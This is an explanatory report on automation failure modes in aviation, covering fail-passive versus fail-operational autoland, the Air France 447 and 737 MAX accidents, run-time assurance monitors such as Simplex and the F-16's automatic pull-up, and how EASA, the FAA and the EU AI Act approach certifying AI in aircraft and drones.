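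When a fail-operational system develops a fault at 150 feet, the outcome depends on the alert height the manufacturer set. If the alert height is 100 feet, the aircraft is still above it and the crew would normally go around. They could in principle switch to a higher decision height instead, but they would have very little time. EASA notes that an alert height somewhat above 100 feet may be useful because a fault above it then leaves time to switch.

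If the alert height is 200 feet, the aircraft has already passed it. The remaining equipment completes the landing and, where necessary, steers the aircraft along the runway. EASA permits the system to suppress the warning to the pilots if the automatic landing can continue and the crew don't need to act, provided that pilots and mechanics can find out about the fault afterwards. Suppressing the warning can be safer because an alarm a few seconds before touchdown could easily prompt an unnecessary and riskier go-around.

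The US has a similar approach, and has long distinguished between fail-passive and fail-operational landing systems and used alert heights. The FAA's May 2026 circular on low-visibility landing systems sets criteria for approving the equipment.

### Why thicker fog calls for a system that continues

A fail-passive system depends on a pilot who can see well enough to take over. For one variant, EASA calculates that the pilot must always have at least 60 metres of ground in view. A pilot climbing away by hand close to the ground has to know whether the wings are level, and in fog the only guide may be a short row of lights set across the runway. On Category III runways these rows are up to 60 metres apart, so a shorter view might not include one. Cockpit height also matters, which is one reason this variant may not suit large aircraft.

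In thicker fog, the pilot could be unable to see anything outside when the autopilot disconnects. The pilot can still go around, and EASA requires every aircraft certified for Category III to be capable of this from any point down to touchdown. But a heavy aircraft keeps sinking for a moment after the engines respond, so it may touch the runway before climbing if the go-around starts very low. For decision heights below 50 feet, the aircraft must therefore be able to go around automatically, and touching the ground must not disconnect the automatic go-around.

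Continuing the landing is quite safe if the remaining equipment works. Suppose a landing computer fails once every 10,000 hours (an invented figure). Descending from 200 feet takes about 16 seconds, so the chance that the surviving computer fails in that time is less than one in two million. It must also steer the aircraft along the runway, which adds some risk, but the system needs to work for less than a minute in all. This assumes that the fault in the first computer doesn't also affect the second.

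Even when the pilots can see, a go-around uses fuel, adds to the crew's workload and requires another approach. EASA allows the landing system's own performance or reliability to cause go-arounds below 500 feet in no more than 5% of approaches. This in effect caps spurious stops, and a manufacturer that tried to make its system safer by having it disconnect at the slightest sign of a problem could breach the limit.

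Manufacturers may not discount these risks on the grounds that thick fog is rare. Even if only one landing in 100 takes place in Category III weather, EASA forbids them to divide the probability of a landing-system failure by 100, and the FAA tells applicants to treat the chance of meeting such weather as 1. The FAA's method also has manufacturers divide the probability of a fault per landing by one hour, however long the flight. A fault with a probability of one in 100 million per landing therefore counts as one in 100 million per hour, which exceeds the catastrophic limit by a factor of ten. If the manufacturer could average it over a ten-hour flight, the same fault would count as one in a billion per hour.

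### Software has no useful failure rate

The calculations so far work best for parts that wear out or break at random. If pumps of a certain type have run for millions of hours, engineers can estimate a failure rate by counting the failures. Two pumps in separate places will usually fail at different times, so multiplying their failure probabilities makes sense.

A software mistake is different because it is in every copy from the day the software is installed. The program may work for years and then go wrong every time a particular combination of inputs arises. If all the landing computers run the same program and receive the same inputs, they can all go wrong together, and the one-in-two-million figure above no longer applies. The FAA makes a similar distinction in its definitions, where an "error", such as a design mistake, may cause a failure but doesn't count as one.

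Testing can't practically establish that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. To be 95% confident of that, an engineer would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure. The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft would take 1,000 years to fly them, and the engineer would have to start the count again after any significant change to the software.

Even the much easier targets for landing accuracy can't be verified by test flights alone. EASA accepts an average probability of one in a million that an automatic landing touches down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway. A typical flight-test programme has 100 landings, and 100 successes would on their own show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. The manufacturer therefore uses simulation to show that the aircraft meets the target, varying the wind, weight and radio signals, and uses the test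 flights to check that the simulator matches the real aircraft. This is reasonable for wind and aerodynamics, which engineers can model. Simulation is much less likely to reveal a software mistake that appears only in circumstances nobody thought to simulate.

Aviation relies on development assurance, which the FAA defines as planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The manufacturer determines how rigorous this work must be by assessing how bad the result of a software failure would be, rather than estimating how often the software will fail. The circular refers to an industry standard for each kind of work, including DO-178 for software.

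DO-178 has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. At level C, tests have to exercise every statement in the program. Level B adds every outcome of every decision. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program deploys the brakes when the wheels are turning and the aircraft is on the ground, the tests must cover the case where both conditions are true and the two cases where only one is. The higher levels also require more independent checking of the work.

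This is a sensible way to allocate effort, and more honest than inventing a failure rate. But an assurance level describes how carefully people worked, and nobody can convert level A into a probability of one in a billion. A manufacturer with a calculated failure rate for its hardware and an assurance level for its software therefore can't combine them into a single number. The FAA seems to accept this. It says that calculation alone is generally insufficient to show that a condition is extremely improbable, and that a design can meet the one-in-a-billion figure and still fall short if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

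Development assurance also depends on classifying severity correctly, because a program in too low a class gets too little scrutiny. Severity often depends on how pilots are expected to respond, and those expectations proved badly wrong for the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error, so specialists judge whether pilots would recognise the problem and respond in time, using simulator tests if necessary. If they conclude that pilots would, analysts may treat the pilots' response as successful.

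A program can also meet its requirements when the requirements are wrong. The process includes checking that they are complete and correct, but reviewers may overlook the same situation as the people who wrote them. Learned components make this harder because much of their behaviour comes from training data rather than written requirements.

For these reasons, the FAA asks for fault containment as well as careful development, so that an error in one part of a system can't spread to the rest. The most convincing protection against an error in landing software is probably a second system with different software, or a simple monitor that can disconnect the landing system. But below the alert height, disconnecting it is safe only if something else can finish the landing.

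## Two airliner accidents: automation that let go and automation that did not

A pilot who takes over from an autopilot may not have enough height to recover even at 35,000 feet, where there is far more to spare than at 150 feet. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 failed closed over the Atlantic, disconnecting because the aircraft's speed readings had become inconsistent. Within a minute, the crew was losing control of an aircraft whose engines and controls still worked. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after an automatic function failed open, repeatedly pushing the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. All 574 people on the three aircraft died.

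### How Air France 447 lost its speed readings

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that catch the oncoming air. The A330 has three. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation, ice crystals probably built up inside the probes faster than the heaters could melt them. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

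The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speed readings. If one reading strays from the others, they drop it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject them as well. This works well when a single probe fails, but ice can block all three probes at once, and then there may be no good reading left.

At 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode with fewer protections. Normally the A330's computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. With the limit working, the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Without reliable airspeed readings, the computers dropped the limit, and the crew had only a stall warning.

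Two other systems behaved differently. Engine thrust stayed at its last value, which was too low for level flight because the crew had just chosen a slightly slower speed. The flight director, which uses a pair of bars on the display to show the pilot where to point the nose, stayed on even when its bars disappeared. The bars came back whenever two speed readings agreed, whereas the autopilot would have needed a button press. One time when the bars came back, they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and the stall warning began seconds later.

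### The stall warning that stopped

The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, rapidly losing speed. The investigators thought his first reaction was understandable in a startled pilot but couldn't fully explain why he kept pulling.

The stall warning sounded briefly at first, then continuously from 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it.

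After 54 seconds the warning stopped, although the stall had become worse. The wing was meeting the air at more than 40 degrees, and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. At that angle, the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots. The designers had programmed the computers to treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid below that speed, partly to prevent false alarms, and the warning could not sound without a valid reading.

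When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he then wrongly raised the nose and the warning stopped. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, so the silence probably didn't decide the outcome. But it made the stall much harder for him to diagnose.

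The stall warning failed open, because the aircraft could go deeper into a stall without any alarm once the sensor data became invalid. Silencing it below 60 knots makes sense on a runway, but in flight it would be safer to keep the warning going until valid data show that the stall is over. The BEA recommended that regulators require a review of how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

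The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

### How one sensor pushed the 737 MAX down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up further when the angle of attack is already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. It operates only when a pilot is flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

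The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS acted on a high reading from either one. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser movement it caused with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, describes the result on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, the crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS started again. When the crew extended the flaps, the nose-down movements stopped for nearly two minutes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few inputs. The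 aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from Australia's accident investigators, the ATSB.

Because MCAS activated repeatedly, small shortfalls in the pilot's corrections could add up to a dangerous error. If a pilot reverses only three-quarters of each MCAS input, four inputs leave the stabiliser as far out of position as one full uncorrected input.

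A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several MCAS inputs, the captain cut the power to the stabiliser motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

In November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots to cut power to the stabiliser motor in this situation and leave it off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, the reading from the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. The crew apparently cut the power after two MCAS inputs, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have restored the power, probably to trim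 the nose up with the motor. MCAS then acted once more, and the aircraft dived.

### Why both faults were rated "major"

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two classes below catastrophic. MCAS therefore didn't have to meet the much stricter requirements for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft, so a design that depended on one sensor could pass.

The rating relied on pilots to correct the unwanted movement. The NTSB reports that Boeing, following FAA guidance, assumed they would readily recognise it, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, trim away the extra force immediately, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing tested this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The tests left out the other effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, so they did not check whether pilots could pick out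 the movement among several alarms. In the actual flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed.

According to Koenig and Krisher's Associated Press report, *Safety board*, Boeing's position was that the pilots should have diagnosed the problem quickly and used a long-standing procedure. The earlier Lion Air crew showed that this was possible. But two of the three crews that met the fault in service crashed, which is hard to reconcile with an assumption that pilots would reliably cope.

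Indonesian investigators told the victims' families that MCAS depended too heavily on one sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Their final report listed nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the report as finding that Boeing set the events in motion but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

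The total loss of airspeed readings on the A330 was also rated "major", because crews were expected to diagnose it quickly and hold a suitable nose angle and thrust. The BEA concluded that the accident did not bear out those assumptions. EASA kept the rating after its test pilots repeated the failure in an Airbus simulator. The simulator result deserves limited weight, because test pilots who know what is coming aren't startled by it.

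### Stopping and continuing compared

| | Air France 447 | 737 MAX accidents |
|---|---|---|
| False input | Three speed readings that disagreed | One angle-of-attack reading that was far too high |
| What the automation did | Rejected the speeds and disengaged | Used the reading and kept lowering the nose |
| State of the aircraft | Nearly level, in cruise | Near the ground, soon after take-off |
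| What the crew had to do | Hold a suitable nose angle and thrust | Trim the nose up, then cut power to the stabiliser motor |
| What made this hard | No message naming the fault, a surprise at night, little practice | Several alarms at once, and a force that kept returning |

After the automation disengaged, a prepared pilot could have managed the A330, because even in the reduced mode it would stay nearly level with little input. The danger came from the crew's response, whereas on the 737 MAX it came from the automation, and the pilots had to counteract it while they worked out what it was doing.

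Keeping the A330's autopilot on would not clearly have been safer. In December 2010 EASA told crews in this situation to wait until the speeds had been plausible for 30 seconds before re-engaging the autopilot, because it might otherwise pitch the aircraft uncontrollably. A better fallback might have been a simple automatic mode that held the nose angle and thrust steady until the probes cleared. This mode would have used motion sensors that don't depend on the pitot probes, and it would have done roughly what pilots were supposed to do under the written procedure.

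MCAS was an easier case because the aircraft can fly normally without it. Switching it off removes some help at high angles of attack, which matters only if the aircraft gets close to a stall.

### How Boeing redesigned MCAS

Boeing's redesign changed MCAS from failing open to failing closed, and in November 2020 the FAA made the change mandatory before the 737 MAX could return to service. The software now compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they disagree by more than a set threshold, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. In 2019, Boeing described the threshold as 5.5 degrees, well below the disagreements of 20 and 59 degrees on the accident flights.

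Comparing two sensors reveals a disagreement but doesn't show which sensor is right, so MCAS can only stop. It would need a third source to carry on safely after a sensor fault. The comparison also misses faults that affect both sensors in the same way, such as both freezing at a similar angle.

The other changes help if a false reading still gets through. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises, rather than starting again every five seconds. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

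### Is a human a safe state?

A pilot needs only a few seconds to hold the nose steady, and the Air France crew had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. But an altitude alert sounded for 34 of those seconds. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent but displayed no message about it. The messages listed the consequences, such as the lost autopilot, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to fear flying too fast. Neither copilot had trained for unreliable speeds or manual flying at high altitude. A simulator exercise a few months earlier had included bad speed readings, but without the stream of messages.

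The Lion Air crew had several minutes but countered MCAS repeatedly without identifying it. The Ethiopian crew had less time and apparently found the right switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim. These cases suggest that, however much time the crew has, a handover is safe only if the aircraft is stable, the crew can tell what has failed, and they have practised the response.

The safety assessments also depended on pilots responding more reliably than anyone had shown they could. Suppose a fault occurs once every 100,000 flight hours, about the limit for a "major" condition, and causes a crash whenever the crew mishandles it. To keep such crashes to one per billion flight hours, crews could mishandle the fault only once in every 10,000 occurrences.

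The BEA looked at 17 similar losses of speed readings, all of which ended safely. The crews rarely used the official procedure, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. Even if these cases were a fair sample, 17 successes out of 17 would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 16% (at 95% confidence). Before the accident, the airline, Airbus and regulators took the lack of serious consequences as reassurance that the procedure was controlling the risk, although crews were mostly handling these events without it.

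### What changed afterwards

Air France replaced its probes and added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed readings, high-altitude flying with reduced protections, and the approach to a stall. The BEA asked for exercises that include surprise, since pilots can't practise being startled if they know what is coming. A 2013 US rule gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls. For the 737 MAX, the FAA required simulator training before pilots flew the redesigned aircraft. Boeing had marketed the MAX as needing no simulator training for pilots qualified on the previous 737.

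Cockpit messages were slower to change. The BEA had asked EASA to study a dedicated warning that would help crews understand this kind of fault. According to the NTSB, the response was classed as only "partially adequate" when the recommendation was closed in February 2019. Seven months later, the NTSB made seven recommendations of its own. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault when they assume that pilots will respond to it promptly. It also called for validated methods of testing those assumptions, and for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

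Congress took up several of these ideas in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. It directed the FAA to require realistic pilot response times in safety assessments of significant design changes. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system, such as MCAS, that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. They also may not promise buyers a particular level of pilot training without a clear disclaimer about the status of that training.

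The Act deals mainly with the evidence behind the choice of whether automation should disengage or continue after a fault, without prescribing either. Safety assessments under the FAA's 2024 circular can still rely on specialists' judgement of how pilots would respond.

Its strictest design requirement barred the FAA, from 27 December 2022, from certifying a new airliner unless the alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to do first. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the 737 MAX by then, and their alerting system did not comply. Congress exempted them that month on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing also had to fit both to the 737 MAX aircraft already in service.

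## AI in aircraft: the European and US approaches

Aircraft certification depends on linking software to written requirements. After the 737 MAX crashes, engineers could trace MCAS's nose-down commands to such requirements because the software had done what its designers specified. The behavior of a neural network trained on examples cannot be traced this way, so regulators need other grounds for approving learned components. One option is run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor supervises the learned component.

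### Why learned components are hard to certify

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides traditional safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the system's surroundings to making the overall safety case. Learned components cause the most trouble at the steps where engineers specify how the system works and verify that it works that way. Verification relies largely on understanding what the implementation does in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

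Suppose a camera system has to find the runway from three miles away. In a conventional program, a reviewer can point to the code that detects the runway's edges and question any line that serves no requirement. A neural network's behaviour may come from millions of numbers adjusted during training, and no particular group of them corresponds to "find the runway". The reviewer therefore can't easily rule out that the network relies on approach lights, as the bear detector relied on snow.

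DO-178's coverage tests don't help much with neural networks. The code that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so processing one photograph may execute nearly every statement. The developers could report almost complete coverage while knowing very little about how the network will handle the next photograph. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of standards like DO-178 to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

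Testing can't cover every possible input either. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Engineers can test a random sample instead, but if the network gets a million independent images right, they can be only 95% confident that its error rate is below about three in a million. At ten images a second, that rate would still allow an error about every nine hours. A single error may be harmless if the software compares each image with the ones before and after it. However, the estimate also assumes that real flights produce the same mix of images as the test.

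### How run-time assurance works

With run-time assurance, engineers don't have to prove that the complex component is always right. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller, which performs better but is hard to verify, with a simple backup that engineers can verify thoroughly. Sha cited the Boeing 777 as an example, because its newer control software had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

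ASTM International, a standards body, published a version of this design for drones in 2017 as F3269, and widened it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard is voluntary. The system repeats a cycle like this many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as a turn.
2. A separate function checks the sensor data and passes them to the monitor.
3. The monitor works out whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe if the complex controller stayed in charge until the next check.
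4. If so, the command goes through. If not, a switch gives control to the backup.
5. The backup flies a simple manoeuvre, such as a climb or a turn away from a boundary. The complex controller may get control back once the aircraft has a comfortable margin, so that the two don't keep swapping.

The condition in step 3 is the hardest to get right. An aircraft can be unharmed but already past the point where the backup could save it, so the monitor has to switch to the backup before then.

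The monitor, the switch and the backup need the most careful development because safety depends on them. The complex controller can be developed less carefully, provided it can't interfere with the other parts.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. The "complex controller" here is the human pilot, who may lose consciousness in a hard turn or become disoriented. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

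Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees at 1,000 feet per second, or roughly 590 knots. If rolling upright and building up the pull takes one second, the aircraft loses about 700 feet in that time. Gravity offsets part of the pull, leaving about four times the acceleration of gravity (129 feet per second squared) to curve the path. The path then has a radius of 1,000² ÷ 129, or about 7,800 feet. Levelling out from 45 degrees takes 7,800 × (1 − cos 45°), or about 2,300 feet of height. The whole recovery uses about 3,000 feet, plus a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position.

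A system that waited until 2,500 feet above the ground would act too late to prevent a crash, while one that acted at 6,000 feet would take over about four seconds before it had to, when an alert pilot could still pull out unaided. Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The developers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. They wanted the system to act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

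The order makes sense because a pull-up in the wrong place could itself kill the pilot or hit another aircraft. It also means that if the system can't trust its own data, it should fail open by withholding the manoeuvre and letting the pilot keep flying without protection. The pilot can also override the system.

In 2016 a trainee pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived at about 650 knots. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system took over at roughly 8,800 feet, and the aircraft levelled out at about 4,400 feet. The US Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots.

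### What a monitor can and cannot check

A monitor can predict a collision with the ground using simple calculations. A simple monitor that checks whether a runway is clear of people is much harder to build, because it would have to recognise people and would probably need a learned component of its own. Radar or another separate sensor may help. Otherwise, designers can restrict what the AI does, for example by limiting it to slow taxiing with a pilot at the brakes.

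The monitor can also have the wrong requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to the earlier work of checking that those requirements cover the hazards, and they cite MCAS as an egregious example. MCAS was fairly simple, so a monitor's simplicity doesn't ensure that its requirements are right. Run-time assurance makes verification easier by shrinking the part that needs it, but safety then depends more on the requirements for the monitor and the backup.

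Even so, I think a separate guard is better than relying on the learned component alone. Bloomfield and Rushby argue similarly about AI in general. They compare trying to fix a weakly assured model by adjusting the model itself to having a fox guard a henhouse.

### What EASA asks for

EASA classifies aviation AI by how much a person hands over to it.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
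|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with the AI |
| 1 | Presents information or suggests decisions | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Selects and carries out some actions | Oversees the AI and can override it |
| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions | Steps in when the system raises an alert |
| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions | Has no role during the operation |

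Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 the agency published Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The agency took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

Applicants have to define the operating conditions the AI can handle, such as visibility or runway type. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, explains that EASA treats this definition as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer can't trace an output to the requirement that produced it, but can show that the output occurred within the declared conditions. The developer also has to show that the training data represent those conditions and that the model can handle cases that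 were not in the training data.

EASA's framework also includes real-time monitoring to check that the system stays within those conditions. According to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, it calls for recording data so that engineers can detect unexpected behaviour.

The fallback guidance in Issue 02 comes closest to run-time assurance. If the evidence about the model leaves too much risk, the applicant should add a separate layer of protection. EASA suggests, for example, monitoring the AI's output, disabling the AI when the output looks wrong, and recovering through a traditional backup. The applicant decides whether this layer is necessary, so EASA does not impose a general duty to fail closed.

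How readily a person can override the system depends on its AI level. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* describes Issue 02's example of an automatic taxiing system, developed with Boeing, which the crew can override and disconnect at any time. At Level 3A, the person may be elsewhere and not paying attention until an alert arrives. *Innovative approaches to approval and certification* (Contissa, Galli and colleagues, 2024) describes supervision at this level as happening on request or when the system is outside its intended conditions. The person would then take over at the hardest moment, as the Air France crew did. EASA (2026) acknowledged the general problem in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, writing that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

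At Level 3B, nobody is available to override the AI. For such cases, Proposed Issue 03 introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent system takes over the human's monitoring role. This system is much like a run-time monitor with a broader task. Because it has to replace a person's general vigilance rather than make a simple check, such as one on height, it may be as hard to verify as the AI it oversees.

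Proposed Issue 03 would also let a developer build an AI system to an assurance level one step lower than usual if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, except where failure would be catastrophic. This is reasonable for a system like the F-16's, because people also die without it. But the developer would have to estimate the safety benefit before the system has a long service record, and would have an incentive to overestimate it.

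### Which European texts are binding

The concept papers are not binding. EASA describes Issue 02 as usable objectives but not "definitive or detailed guidance", and following it doesn't guarantee approval. But EASA can apply its contents to a particular aircraft project through a special condition, an extra requirement for designs that existing rules don't adequately cover. It issued one in *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* (2022), finding that the specifications for small aeroplanes lacked adequate provisions on explaining an AI's behaviour and on ethics. A special condition binds the applicant whose project it covers, so a developer may have to meet requirements from the concept papers long before they become general rules.

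EASA began those general rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. The notice proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness and ways to comply with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and AI that learns from data. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal initially limits how critical the AI's function can be, and bars safety-related AI from continuing to learn in service. This ban makes certification much more manageable, because the model used in flight remains the one regulators approved. A pilots' association wants to go further and keep humans as the sole decision-makers.

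The consultation closed on 10 March 2026, and the text remains a proposal. Even after adoption, EASA's specifications take legal effect only through the regulations and project requirements that refer to them.

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes a two-stage plan in which a second proposal, due in 2026, would incorporate the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. The second proposal had not appeared by 26 July 2026, when EASA listed only two numbered rule proposals for the year, on aerodromes and environmental standards. The agency's September conference paper mentions only the 2025 proposal, so the second was probably still to come. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show the current phase of the work running to 2027.

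### How Article 108 brings in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its requirements for high-risk AI to aircraft makers indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law. As passed in 2024, the article requires the European Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes future detailed rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones that concern AI used as a safety component. The requirements cover matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight (Article 14) and robustness (Article 15).

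An aircraft maker therefore encounters the AI Act's ideas through aviation rules and deals with an aviation regulator. EASA presents the 2025 proposal as its response to these requirements. It also wants a framework that could later extend to other areas, and its terms of reference for the project list regulations on pilot licensing, aerodromes and ground handling.

"Take into account" is a weaker duty than "apply", and the difference could matter at Level 3B. EASA intends delegated oversight to meet the Act's requirement for effective human oversight, but a reader could reasonably disagree, because Article 14 is about oversight by people and delegated oversight gives that job to a machine. The weaker wording gives the Commission some room to accept delegated oversight.

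### The FAA's roadmap and the unfinished industry standard

The FAA has published a plan for AI but no equivalent proposed specifications. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, favours working within the existing certification system, starting with lower-risk uses and relying on industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Engineers can test a learned system before approval and check each new version, but a learning system could start to behave differently after they test it.

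The roadmap created no requirements, so existing law still applies. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in one of them. An airliner with a neural network would still have to meet section 25.1309, and the FAA could add special conditions for anything the rules didn't anticipate. The advantage is that nobody can get a general certificate for a model and then put it to a more dangerous use. But developers know less in advance about what evidence will be enough than they do under the European texts.

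The two approaches may converge. The group that helped develop the European proposal included the FAA, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

Both regulators also hope to use a joint industry standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. The engineering body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting it to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178 does for conventional software. It was unfinished when EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024. EASA's September 2026 overview doesn't mention a finished version, which is weak evidence that drafting continues. Following the standard won't be a recognised way to get an aircraft approved until a regulator accepts it.

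### When a drone loses its operator

Drones have needed a default response to the loss of human control for much longer. When the radio link fails, the aircraft may be working perfectly, but nobody can direct it. It could hover, return to its launch point, continue its route, land immediately or shut off its motors. Each option can be dangerous. For example, a drone returning to its launch point may cross a helicopter's path, and one that lands immediately may come down on a road.

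EU product rules from 2019 require drones in several common classes (C1 to C3) to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost control link or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people on the ground and in the air. The manufacturer can choose the manoeuvre. Part 107, the US rules for small drones, puts the duty on the operator. The operator must check the link before flying and make sure that the aircraft won't pose an undue hazard if they lose control of it for any reason. Neither the EU rules nor Part 107 require a drone simply to stop when it loses the link.

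Predictability matters because everyone else has to keep out of the drone's way. In the US, a larger drone can signal a lost link to air traffic controllers by transmitting transponder code 7400. If the controllers also know its planned route, they can move other aircraft.

That works only if the drone follows its plan. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link in Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning to base as it should have, and it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The fault was in the emergency behaviour, so the Navy would have had little reason to notice it on flights where the link worked.

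### When automation takes over from the pilot

Emergency automatic landing is designed for the loss of the pilot rather than the loss of the control link. The FAA first certified Garmin's Autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a small turboprop. A passenger can activate the system with a button if the pilot collapses, and it can activate itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot.

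Garmin's Autoland is conventional automation rather than a learned model. Contissa and colleagues note that advanced automation and AI are different, and that one is possible without the other. Autoland gives a small aircraft a backup that can reach a safe state, the part of run-time assurance that airliner designers find hardest to provide.

The standard of comparison also differs from that for everyday automation. A system that crashed on one landing in 100 would be unacceptable for routine flights, but it would be far better than leaving the landing to passengers who can't fly. Unwanted activation may be the greater concern, since the system would then take over from a healthy pilot, so it must be easy to cancel.

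Garmin says the first complete use of Autoland in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado. According to the operator, the aircraft lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen with two pilots and no passengers aboard, which triggered Autoland automatically. The pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they chose to leave the system on while they dealt with an uncertain situation. Its automated radio message wrongly reported that the pilot was incapacitated. The aircraft was going to land whether or not anyone answered the controllers, and the message led them to clear the way for it.

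## The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital: the cost of stopping and of not stopping

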